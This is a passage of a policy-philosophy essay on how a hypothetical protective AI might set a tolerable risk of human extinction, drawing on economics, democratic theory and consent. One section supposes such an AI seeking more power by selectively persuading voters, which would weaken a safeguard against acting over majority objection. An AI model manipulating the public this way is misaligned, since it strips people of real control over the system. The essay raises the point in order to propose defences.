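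Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the figure to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure falls to 5.9%. Adding concern for one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little.

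Jones's result also contains a risk limit, though he doesn't call it one. After spending nearly a sixth of everything they produce, people in the main case still face a 0.67% chance of extinction. No one can remove half a percentage point of that risk. People could reduce the other 0.17 points further, but choose not to because the next cut would cost more than it is worth to them. The stopping rule therefore leaves a risk more than a million times that of the test project.

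The inputs are uncertain enough that no one should build the 0.67% into a machine. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, stresses the huge uncertainty about the parameters but praises the attempt, because economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, identify a deeper difficulty, which is that analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI and so do not know which events need probabilities. Someone who assesses a new drug, by contrast, knows what liver damage is and has to estimate how often it will happen.

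### Why the limit should tighten as people get richer

A limit based on willingness to pay will change as people get richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write that "safety is a luxury." A rich person suffers less than a poor person from giving up a tenth of their income, and has a better life to protect.

In their model, new technology keeps making the world more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. At first the planner gives up nothing and the yearly risk climbs. Later, safety becomes worth the lost consumption, and the risk falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economists' proposal that pollution rises as a country industrialises and then declines.

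Humanity's survival again depends on γ. A society lasts forever only if the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. When γ is above 1, the planner eventually cuts the yearly risk by a constant percentage each year, so the total is finite. At 1, the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the total grows without limit. Below 1, the risk settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

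In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, with γ at 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, risk is about 0.1% a year today and rises to nearly 0.2% over the next quarter of a century before falling. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. They assume the starting risk, and they find it potentially unappealing that their planner does nothing about safety for so long. But the example shows that a rule based on costs and benefits can allow risk to rise for decades.

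A protective AI that followed this approach would have to keep updating the value of a statistical life (VSL). If it froze the VSL at today's level, it would allow risks that richer people would pay to avoid. It would also have to be careful about stopping growth, because in this model a society whose technology and income stay the same faces the same risk every year until a catastrophe happens.

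*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on how parents value their descendants' lives, finds that a higher chance of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. An AI that took its discount rate from people's behaviour might therefore relax the limit just when the danger was growing.

### One death at a time, or everyone at once

The data behind the VSL come from risks such as car crashes and industrial accidents, which kill one or a few people at a time. When a worker accepts extra pay for a dangerous job, she expects her children, her friends and her country to outlive her. Her wage therefore doesn't measure how much she would want to be paid to accept a risk that threatened them too.

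Jones concedes this. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He says many people feel the two are different, and that taking this feeling seriously could lead to stricter limits. People dispute whether it is rational to be especially averse to catastrophes, but either way, extinction destroys things people value besides their own lives.

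Economists can try to price those things too. Shulman and Thornley adopt a proposal by the lawyers Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein to include in cost-benefit analysis what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The American Justice Department has already reasoned this way when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-run future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe.

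Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on climate catastrophes, treated the value of civilisation as a separate quantity, a counterpart to the VSL for the loss of everything at once. Economists can't infer it from wages, as they can the VSL. When the evidence can't rule out extreme damage, the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on this number. A survey cited by Shulman and Thornley suggests that people's answers about it could be unstable. The share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also supposed that future life would be much better than life today.

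*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects weighing costs and benefits when ruin is possible. It argues that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite and any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. But infinite harm multiplied by a probability of 1% or of one in a trillion trillion is still infinite, so an AI that reasoned this way couldn't prefer the smaller risk to the larger one. Like an AI with a limit of zero, it would also have to forbid ordinary life. Economists therefore have good reason to insist on a finite number, though they disagree about which one.

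### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

People can't pay more for safety than they have, but they could demand any amount to give it up, and most would refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. When people have a right to be free of a risk, a method based on willingness to pay may therefore undervalue avoiding it, because it treats safety as something they must buy.

The standard reply is that the two amounts should be nearly the same for very small risks, since neither payment would make anyone noticeably richer or poorer. In the test project, each person faces a one-in-a-billion chance of death. At a VSL of $10 million, the standard price of that risk is one cent. If the benefit were spread evenly, everyone would get about 12 cents, so people could demand twelve times the standard price and still come out ahead. People who say that no amount of money could make up for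 a one-in-a-billion risk probably take much larger risks on the road to save a few minutes.

The reply fails for large risks, as Jones's own table shows. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption doesn't make up for an extinction risk above 7.1% unless people also live longer. Multiplying a risk above that level by $10 million per person would therefore be meaningless.

It also assumes that somebody actually pays. Suppose the 10,000 volunteers keep the whole benefit, which comes to $100,000 each. Cost-benefit analysis still approves the project because the volunteers could send everyone on Earth a cent and have $918 million left, but it doesn't require them to send the money. An economist could answer that the AI should charge the volunteers the $82 million and pass it on, which would at least stop people from imposing risks on others without compensating them. Even then, the people who received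 a cent would have had no chance to refuse it.

### Whose lives, and at what price

Poorer people can't pay as much for safety, so the method puts a lower price on their lives. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of life is worth about $240,000 to an average American, but about $50,000 to somebody who consumes half as much. The value falls to zero at a consumption of about $5,700 a year and is negative below that. Jones fitted the formula to the average American, and he doesn't claim that it holds for the world's poorest people. A protective AI responsible for everyone could not use the formula without changing it.

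The usual remedy is to put the same price on every life. Shulman and Thornley value all American lives equally, and an AI could do the same for the whole world. But a lower common price would make it easier to justify endangering rich and poor alike. At $1 million a life, the test project would cost $8.2 million instead of $82 million.

Some economists would defend putting a lower price on poorer people's lives for those people's own sake. A family that needs food and medicine may not want to give them up for a tiny gain in safety, and Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on an AI that could make them much richer. If an AI charged every project the American price, it might block a risky technology that would lift millions of people out of poverty and that they would have chosen. This defence is persuasive when poor people get the benefits. It doesn't justify a lower price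 for the villager in the test project, who shares the danger but gets none of the billion that the volunteers share.

The answer also depends on who is counted. The calculation for the $400 billion programme includes only Americans, because it is advice to an American government. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge a case for including foreigners, whom American officials already counted when they estimated the harm done by carbon dioxide. In their example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

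| Who counts in the test project | Expected deaths | Cost at $10 million each | Result against $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 0.33 | $3.3 million | allowed |
| Everyone alive | 8.2 | $82 million | allowed |
| Kent's 10^17 future lives as well | about 100 million | about $1,000 trillion | forbidden by a factor of a million |

A protective AI guards all of humanity, so it should count people in every country. Whether it should also count people who may never exist is a much harder question. A price based on what living people will pay counts future people only if the living choose to spend money on them. Shulman and Thornley accept that. They think longtermists should try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the future, but should not press governments to do more than those citizens are willing to pay for.

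## The public sets the limit by democratic choice

Kent, Shulman and Thornley would let public opinion decide how much weight policy gives to future lives. A democrat would let the public choose the whole limit and leave experts to estimate the risks.

How much risk a benefit is worth depends on how much people care about knowledge, money, privacy and staying alive, and scientists have no special authority on that. Everyone also bears the result. If a committee accepts an extinction risk of one in a million a year, a farmer in Bolivia who has probably never heard of the committee runs the same risk as its members.

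### Cremer and Kemp's argument

The experts are also an unusual group. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, describes existential risk research as concentrated in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, heavily dependent on very rich donors and led mostly by moral philosophers. Cremer and Kemp were working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes in the field when they posted the paper.

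Cremer and Kemp call the field's most influential set of ideas the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the view that exploring ways of living beyond the present human form is valuable), total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live) and strong longtermism (the view that the best choice is sometimes the one with the best effects on the far future). They think few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

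The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to reject this comparison. A protective AI that used Bostrom's definition would have to treat a permanent ban on a dangerous technology as a possible existential catastrophe.

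Cremer and Kemp also worry about what experts might recommend for the sake of safety. Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officers can send police or drones to stop anyone building something catastrophic. A protective AI with a strict limit might need something similar. Some people would accept that and others would find it appalling, so Cremer and Kemp don't want a small group to accept it on everyone's behalf. They add that governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency, and that the nuclear threat led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

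Cremer and Kemp want policies on existential risk to go through citizens' assemblies and then to the wider public for approval, because the public will bear the risk. They also argue that humanity's future is a shared project, that diverse groups judge better than narrow ones, and that voters can block extreme measures. They support the last claim with evidence that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars. They think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a distant utopia.

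### Whether voters would judge well

The claim about diverse groups rests partly on models in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a more uniform group of individually better ones. Other defenders of democracy use a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that most voters have even a 50% chance of being right on subjects such as existential risk, and point out that real voters don't judge independently.

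Another difficulty is that these results apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as how likely a virus is to escape from a laboratory. If the risk limit is a value judgement, as supporters of democratic choice say, it may have no correct answer. The argument from accuracy therefore supports voters mainly on factual questions, where experts have their greatest advantage.

Critics of Cremer and Kemp also objected that the scientists who advise governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are highly educated and unrepresentative too, yet few people want to replace them with randomly chosen citizens. Cremer and Kemp don't propose this either, since members of a citizens' assembly normally hear from experts before they decide. The critics also pointed out that majorities have held terrible views about women, animals and people of other races, and that small minorities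 were right to oppose them. But those minorities had to persuade other people, and had no machine that could enforce their opinions on everyone.

The critics' best example is the independent central bank, which seems to control inflation better than elected politicians do. But in Britain the elected government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. Voters could likewise set the risk limit and leave the AI to judge which projects exceed it.

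### Turning votes into a number

Suppose each voter has a preferred limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. A stricter limit restricts her more than she thinks necessary, and a looser one exposes her to more danger than she will accept. Then the median of these preferred limits, with half the voters on either side, beats any other limit in a majority vote between the two.

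If five voters' highest acceptable yearly risks are 10^−4, 10^−6, 10^−8, 10^−10 and zero, the median is 10^−8. The three strictest voters would defeat a proposal to raise the limit from 10^−8 to 10^−6, and the three most permissive would defeat a proposal to lower it to 10^−10.

The mean of the five limits is about 2 × 10^−5 a year, roughly 2,000 times higher than the median, because the most permissive voter's limit accounts for almost all of it. Averaging would also give voters a reason to exaggerate. If that voter claimed to accept certain extinction, the mean would jump to 20% a year, but the median would stay at 10^−8.

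Unanimity gives zero, because the strictest voter accepts nothing else. A rule that four voters out of five must find the limit acceptable gives 10^−10. The test project's risk of one in a billion falls between the results:

| Rule | Yearly limit | Result for the test project |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 2 × 10^−5 | passes by a factor of 20,000 |
| Simple majority (median) | 10^−8 | passes by a factor of 10 |
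| Four-fifths must accept the risk | 10^−10 | fails by a factor of 10 |
| Unanimity | zero | fails |

If the median limits the total risk from all activities, it allows only ten projects like this one each year. The ballot would therefore have to specify whether voters were choosing a yearly total or a limit for each activity.

Requiring a supermajority protects more of the people who want a strict limit, but only if the supermajority is needed to allow a risk. Suppose the AI already has a limit and any change needs four votes out of five. If the present limit is 10^−6, only three voters want to tighten it. If it is 10^−10, only three want to loosen it. Whoever chose the first limit could therefore set it anywhere from 10^−10 to 10^−6, a range spanning a factor of 10,000, and it would stay in place. A democracy could partly prevent this by letting a simple majority tighten the limit and requiring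 a supermajority to loosen it.

A citizens' assembly is a smaller group, usually chosen by lot, that hears evidence and discusses it before deciding. Its members could spend weeks on a question that most voters would consider for a few minutes. Cremer and Kemp report that people often become more concerned and readier to act after deliberation, and that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching changes.

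Chance affects the result, though. In a random assembly of 100 people, the median member will usually come from somewhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the population. If people's limits were spread evenly across six powers of ten, the limits at those two percentiles would differ by a factor of about 16. Several assemblies, or one much larger one, would reduce this effect. A referendum on the assembly's proposal would also give everyone else a say.

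### How much risk people say they would accept

Most surveys about AI and extinction ask how likely people think it is, which doesn't show how much risk they would accept. A 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer to measuring this. In it, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Noetel puts a passenger's risk of dying at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year.

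In a population of 8.2 billion, 150 expected deaths a year correspond to an annual chance of about 1 in 55 million of killing everyone. The test project would pass that limit by a factor of 18. But respondents may have meant only that AI should be very safe, without any such figure in mind.

In response to another question, half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the other half would accept it, the median limit here is around 1%, more than 500,000 times the limit based on aviation. Part of the gap is reasonable, because this question offered enormous benefits and a catastrophe need not kill everybody. Even so, the same sample produced two very different limits, and a referendum that didn't specify the benefits could get almost any answer.

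Noetel reports that 80% of the Australians would also support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. They were choosing the safer of two options, so their answers don't show that they find a 0.5% risk acceptable. But the result suggests that many people would want a protective AI to make a dangerous project wait for better precautions. Noetel uses the results to argue for stronger regulation. The survey covered only one rich country, so it can't give a limit for the world.

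American voters seem to give the subject little attention. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The title's "don't care" is stronger than those answers support. A person may fear extinction and still care more about an election issue that politicians seem able to fix. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A referendum campaign on the risk limit might therefore focus mostly on jobs.

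### Telling a millionth from a billionth

The smallest chance of catastrophe in the answers Noetel reports is 0.5%, five million times the risk of the test project. Results like these are little help in predicting how voters would choose between one in a million and one in a billion. Porter and Gibbons note that people tend to underreact to risks that involve very large numbers or hard-to-calculate probabilities. A voter who feels both risks are practically zero might choose either, although one in a million is a thousand times larger.

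Comparisons could help voters understand small probabilities. One chance in a million is like picking a particular minute at random from the past two years, and one in a billion is like picking one from the past 1,900 years. But how the risk is described could change the vote. Three accurate descriptions of the test project could leave different impressions. "Eight expected deaths" sounds worse than "a one-in-a-billion chance", and either may sound milder than "a chance of killing every child on Earth".

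An assembly could consider several descriptions of the risk and then ask its members whether they still agreed with their first answers. Voters could also choose between packages of consequences, where one might allow more medical research and another might bring fewer searches of private homes or a lower chance of extinction. Experts would then work out the limit each package implied. This would make the decision easier to understand but give more influence to whoever designed the packages.

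### A world vote and its minorities

No existing institution could hold the vote. Many people live under governments that don't allow free elections, and some of those governments would probably refuse to let their citizens take part. People not yet born couldn't vote.

Countries could vote separately and combine their results, but the outcome might not be what most people in the world want. For example, there might be three countries with three voters each. In each of the first two, two people want a limit of 10^−4 and one wants 10^−10. In the third, all three want 10^−10. The national medians are 10^−4, 10^−4 and 10^−10, so a vote among countries would choose 10^−4. But five of the nine people want 10^−10, so a single election would choose that limit, which is a million times lower.

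Supporters of democratic choice can answer that imperfect representation is better than none. Until a fair world election is possible, a large assembly drawn by lot from many countries might come closest. Some government or company would still have to organise it, and the AI's developers would have to obey the result.

Even a perfect world election would let the majority risk the minority's lives. If the median of the five votes above sets the limit, one voter faces 100 times the risk she accepts, and another faces some risk although he accepts none. Neither can move somewhere else to avoid it. Defenders of democracy usually reply that any shared limit will dissatisfy someone when people disagree, and that a majority's choice dissatisfies fewer people than a minority's would.

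Extinction also differs from an ordinary case in which a majority harms a minority, because the majority would die too. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to be careful for this reason. But the benefits may be uneven even if everyone faces the same danger. If 60% of the world shared the test project's $1 billion, each of them would gain about 20 cents, and the other 40% would face the same risk without gaining anything.

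### An argument from Rawls

The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed that just principles are those people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He called this imagined situation the original position. The people in it also don't know which generation they belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote for everyone.

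Porter and Gibbons argue that concern about existential risk gives these people a reason not to insist on democracy. They must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and none of them would want those principles to have made extinction harder to prevent. They would also know that most voters are badly informed about politics and many don't reason carefully about it, because both take effort and one vote rarely matters. And they would know that elected politicians favour benefits that arrive before the next election.

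These facts don't prove that democracy is worse than the alternatives, and Porter and Gibbons don't claim that they do. They compare choosing a political system to betting on horse races when only one horse is in view and it has casts on three of its legs. The other horses might be in worse shape, but the gambler has no good reason to expect this one to win every race. Porter and Gibbons want societies to be free to experiment with some non-democratic systems that protect the other basic liberties.

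Porter and Gibbons claim to have found a significant reason against requiring democracy, but they leave open whether it outweighs everything in democracy's favour. Rawls defends an equal vote mainly on the ground that it supports citizens' self-respect, and Porter and Gibbons don't try to settle the dispute over that defence.

Porter and Gibbons ask which political system would reduce existential risk the most. Defenders of democracy can reply that a risk limit also determines how much freedom and prosperity people give up. A government could achieve a very low risk by banning most research and watching everyone, but its citizens might reasonably prefer a little more danger. Porter and Gibbons's argument therefore gives much more reason to let experts enforce the limit than to let them choose it.

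The proposed experiments are also a poor fit for a protective AI. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which system handles it best, so they would judge systems by more general signs of informed, long-term decision-making. But if a small council controlled a protective AI and governed badly, citizens might have no way to end the experiment.

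Both sides could support a citizens' assembly that set the risk limit, although Cremer and Kemp would also want the wider public to approve the result. They disagree about whether such an assembly is democratic. Porter and Gibbons define democracy by equal and universal suffrage, so they count government by randomly chosen citizens as non-democratic. They think it might do better than democracy because its members don't need to win elections. Cremer and Kemp see citizens' assemblies as one of the main ways to make decisions more democratic.

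### When the AI informs the voters

Voters would need someone to explain the risks, and the protective AI might know more about those risks than anyone else. It might also be very good at changing voters' minds, and few people have a firm opinion about whether the limit should be 10^−7 or 10^−9.

An AI that wanted more power could exaggerate the dangers so that voters chose a stricter limit, which would give it more to forbid. It wouldn't need to lie if it could choose which true facts to emphasise. Such persuasion would also weaken the safeguard in Goertzel's design, which inhibits the machine from acting against a strong majority, because the machine could persuade the majority first.

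Supporters of democratic choice can reply that experts and politicians are open to persuasion too, and that a small committee gives a manipulative AI fewer people to win over. They can also keep the protective AI out of the campaign. Separate teams, using different AI systems or none, could publish their own risk estimates, and an assembly could question the teams in public. The first vote would be safest before the protective AI was switched on. Any later vote to change the limit would be harder to protect, because the AI would by then be monitoring voters to do its protective work.

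## Each person consents to their own risk

Any vote on the risk limit sets one limit for people who want different ones. Someone who bases the limit on individual consent would ask why everyone needs the same one, since people already choose jobs, sports and medical treatments with very different chances of death.

An elderly chemist might accept a one-in-ten chance of dying to finish her life's work, while a father of young children might refuse a one-in-a-million chance. Neither is making a mistake, because they know better than any committee or machine what they would be risking their lives for, and they would bear the result. Neither death would noticeably affect humanity's survival, which is all that a protective AI has a mandate to protect. On this view, the AI should not hold both of them to the same level of risk.

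### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for the harm principle, which holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him but not to compel him, because "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign."

Mill had a practical reason to distrust majorities on what a person may do to himself. He thought they were as likely to be wrong as right, because they are guessing at another person's good or just expressing their distaste. He expected majorities to be right more often than not about how people may treat one another, since voters are then judging their own interests.

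Mill's example of an unsafe bridge applies this to risk. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man might cross safely and has been warned of the danger, he should be free to cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

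When an act endangers other people, Mill thought society may step in before any harm occurs, because "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public takes the act out of the province of liberty. He didn't say how large the risk has to be. He also thought that probable harm doesn't always justify interference. For example, society rightly allows competitive examinations, even though the winners make the losers worse off.

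Mill also warned that almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so a government that wants to prevent crime can find a plausible reason to restrict nearly anything. A protective AI could use the same reasoning to restrict chemistry lessons. Because poisons have legitimate uses, Mill suggested labelling them and recording each buyer's name, address and purpose instead of banning them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could keep similar records.

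### When consent removes a wrong

Mill's protected sphere includes acts that affect other people with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". *Harm to Self*, by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986), works out in detail what such consent requires. In Feinberg's version of the harm principle, a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Consent removes the wrong but not the setback. If a boxer agreed to a fight, his opponent doesn't wrong him by breaking his nose, even though the injury leaves him worse off.

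Valid consent is an act, such as signing a form or saying yes. A private feeling of willingness isn't enough, because it doesn't make a person partly responsible for what follows, as giving permission does. The person must also be competent, which rules out infants and people with severe delusions. She must know the relevant facts and must not be choosing under threats, manipulation or a passing state such as rage or exhaustion.

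Hardly anyone meets all these conditions perfectly, so Feinberg sets a higher standard when the possible harm is greater. We should question a man who is pouring arsenic on his eggs, but not one who mistakes cherry jam for strawberry. Because death is irreversible, we need especially good evidence that a person who agrees to risk it means it.

A voluntary choice can still be foolish. Feinberg repeats a story from the philosopher Richard Arneson about a famous climber who stuffed himself with beer and ice cream and then tried to climb a hard cliff by flashlight. If the man had always been reckless, the climb may have been perfectly in character.

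Poverty and confinement make it harder to judge whether a choice is voluntary. Feinberg imagines a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who can leave after the tenth if he spends a year as the subject of a dangerous medical experiment. He has little choice compared with a free person, but he may have chosen freely if we take his imprisonment as given. A protective AI would face the same difficulty whenever poor people volunteered for dangerous work because they needed the money.

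### From one climber to everyone

A climber who is alone on a mountain, sober and familiar with the route, can consent to all of the danger to her life, even if her chance of dying is 1 in 100. That is ten million times the risk that the test project imposes on any one person. Her family would grieve if she died, and Mill accepted that people who hurt themselves may seriously affect those close to them. But he would let society punish her only if she broke a definite duty to someone else, such as supporting her children.

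If the climber falls, rescuers may have to climb after her. They can also consent to the risk, provided they volunteered and may turn back. If they are legally required to climb, they haven't agreed to the danger, and the climber might have to give up her claim to a rescue before she sets out. Insurance can cover the expense. Feinberg discusses a proposal by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin that motorcyclists could buy extra medical insurance, so that the public wouldn't have to pay for their injuries or force them to wear helmets.

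In rare circumstances, one person's death endangers everyone else. Feinberg describes a garrison under attack in which a bored defender decides to kill himself, saying that his life is his own. The fight is so close that losing him may doom the others, so his choice concerns them too. The same would be true of the only doctor in a refuge that held the last few hundred people on Earth. Almost no one is that hard to replace in a world of 8.2 billion people.

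Suppose a volunteer lets researchers infect her with an engineered virus. If she stays in isolation until she can no longer infect anyone, only she and the staff are in danger, and they have all agreed to it. If she goes home early, she may share a bus with people who have never heard of the trial. Her consent and the staff's, however well informed, don't cover the danger to those people.

Asking more people for consent helps only if the infection stops with them. Her family might agree to have her back, but they would then go to work and school, and they can't consent for their colleagues and classmates. If each infected person passes the virus to more than one other, the group whose consent she needs could grow to include nearly everyone.

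A group whose experiment could kill everybody can't confine the risk to its own members. The scientists may be competent, informed and unanimous, but they can consent only for themselves. Feinberg imagines a Dr Brink, who has spent ten years designing a pair of wings and wants to jump with them, although most experts think they will fail. Feinberg thinks Brink has a right to make his own scientific mistake. Physicists who trust their own calculations over the protective AI's estimate don't have that right if their mistake would kill everyone else too.

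### Nozick on crossing boundaries

Getting consent from everyone in danger may be impractical, so perhaps people could impose risks without consent and compensate those they endanger. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her, which others cross if they break her arm or take her car without permission. He asked whether society should forbid all such crossings or allow them as long as the crosser pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off.

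Nozick rejected a general permission to cross people's boundaries without their consent as long as they are compensated. People would live in fear of assault even if they knew they would be compensated for it, and those who were afraid but never attacked would receive nothing. The rule would also give all the gain from the exchange to the person who crosses the boundary. A woman who sells her car can hold out for more than the lowest price she would accept, but if someone takes it and pays full compensation, she gets only that lowest price. Some injuries, especially death, may also be impossible to compensate.

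But he also thought it too strict to forbid every act that might cross a boundary. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and an aircraft may crash into a house. Many ordinary acts endanger somebody, and a society that banned them all would hardly be free.

An obvious compromise is to forbid only risks whose expected harm to someone exceeds a threshold, but Nozick saw that a theory of natural rights has no good place to set it. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and it is hard to see why an expected harm worth a penny should be treated differently. The test project raises this problem, since its risk to each person was priced earlier at one cent.

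He allowed that society might treat different risks differently. It might ban a risky act, allow it if the person pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if she pays everyone she exposes to the risk. When society bans an act that only might have hurt someone, it may owe compensation for the ban. An epileptic who is banned from driving might never have had an accident, so the people made safer by the ban should help pay his taxi fares. They owe nothing to a man who is banned from playing Russian roulette on other people.

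Nozick applied the same reasoning to companies that sell protection. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he let the dominant company stop outsiders from enforcing justice in their own way, because the outsiders would put their neighbours at risk of violence, but he required that the outsiders be compensated. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's wider justification of the state fails at every step.

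A protective AI would be a dominant protector on a far larger scale. If it closed a virus laboratory that had never leaked, the staff would have a claim like the epileptic's. The test project's volunteers have a weaker claim, since running a unique and dangerous experiment isn't part of an ordinary life.

### A debt that nobody can pay

After a fatal explosion at a factory, the company or its insurer can pay the victims' families. The money doesn't help the dead, but it supports the people who depended on them and gives other companies a reason to be careful. If the test project caused human extinction, its volunteers would owe $82,000 trillion at $10 million a life, but nobody would be left to pay the money, receive it or enforce the debt.

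Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this. An insurer that covered extinction would collect premiums every year and never pay a claim, because extinction would destroy both the insurer and the claimants. It would therefore have no financial reason to charge a dangerous project more than a safe one.

If the volunteers instead sent everyone the cent in advance without having to ask, they would be acting like the man who takes the car and leaves the lowest price. People with a right to refuse might have demanded far more, and some would have refused any payment because they don't think one group may buy the right to gamble with humanity. Paying them is fairer than giving them nothing, but they still haven't consented to the risk.

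### One person's veto

If consent alone decides, the test project needs about 8.2 billion agreements and has 10,000, or roughly one in every 820,000 people. Even if everyone else decided independently and each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that they would all agree would be about e^(−8.2), or 1 in 3,600. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and unless parents may consent for them, no project that endangers everyone could go ahead.

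A veto would also let the last person to sign demand almost the whole $1 billion, so everyone would have a reason to sign last.

The same rule would stop most ordinary activity. Drivers endanger pedestrians, factories endanger people who breathe their smoke, and medical laboratories endanger their neighbours. None of them has asked everyone they put at risk for consent. If consent were required, a single objector could close a road that thousands use. The builders of the protective AI would also need everyone's consent, because the AI might malfunction and harm anyone.

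If everyone must consent to their own risk, even a rescue could require everyone's permission. Suppose deflecting an asteroid carries a small chance of making the impact worse. One person could then veto the deflection and leave everybody else to die. A defender of the veto might answer that the objector isn't harming anyone, only declining to allow a rescue, and Mill did treat punishing people for failing to prevent harm as the exception. Even so, few people would want a protective AI to let humanity die in order to respect one person's refusal.

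Feinberg offers a better justification for acting without consent in an emergency. A passer-by may push a stranger out of the path of a truck without asking her, because she would almost certainly agree, there is no time to ask, and the push prevents a serious harm. A protective AI with only hours to deflect an asteroid could use the same justification. The test project could not, because there is time to ask, the project offers people about 12 cents each instead of saving their lives, and there is no overwhelming evidence that they would agree.

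The usual way to avoid the veto is to require consent only above a certain level of risk. If that level were one in a million, the test project would pass easily. For comparison, at the British traffic risk that HSE used, 1 in 10,000 a year, a person faces a one-in-a-billion chance of death every five minutes.

Exempting small risks from the consent requirement abandons consent as the source of the risk limit, because someone has to choose the one-in-a-million threshold, and that number then becomes the limit. If the AI allows a project over a woman's objection, it can't give her consent as the reason. A majority might have chosen the number, but Mill pointed out that so-called self-government is government "of each by all the rest". Some philosophers allow small risks when everyone benefits from a shared practice, and Yudkowsky would ask what she would want if she knew more, but neither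 approach requires her actual agreement.

### Dangers that stay with the volunteers

Suppose the 10,000 volunteers could move the experiment to a remote base where an accident would kill only them, but the chance of an accident would rise to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths would be ten, compared with 8.2 in the original project, so anyone who looked only at that number would prefer the original. Someone who judged by consent would allow the move and forbid the original, because everyone who might die at the base chose to be there.

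This is a strong claim to freedom, even if the project is unwise or useless. The volunteers may want to set a record, or to test a theory that every other physicist rejects. A protective AI could check that they understand the danger and that nobody is forcing them, and insist on a remote site or a long quarantine. If those precautions keep the danger away from everyone else, it should let the volunteers proceed, even if it expects many of them to die. It should look for such precautions before banning a project.

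The claim weakens if the base lasts long enough for people to have children there, because the children won't have volunteered. It also depends on how well the precautions work. If a quarantine has a one-in-a-trillion chance of letting a deadly virus reach the rest of the world, 8.2 billion people bear that risk without having agreed to it. The AI still needs a limit on that risk, and the volunteers can't set it.

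## Humanity's extrapolated preferences set the limit

Nobody can collect informed consent from 8.2 billion people, but a capable enough AI might predict what they would say if they understood the danger. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should take its instructions from such predictions. He doesn't discuss risk limits, so readers have to derive any limit from his rules.

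### What people would want

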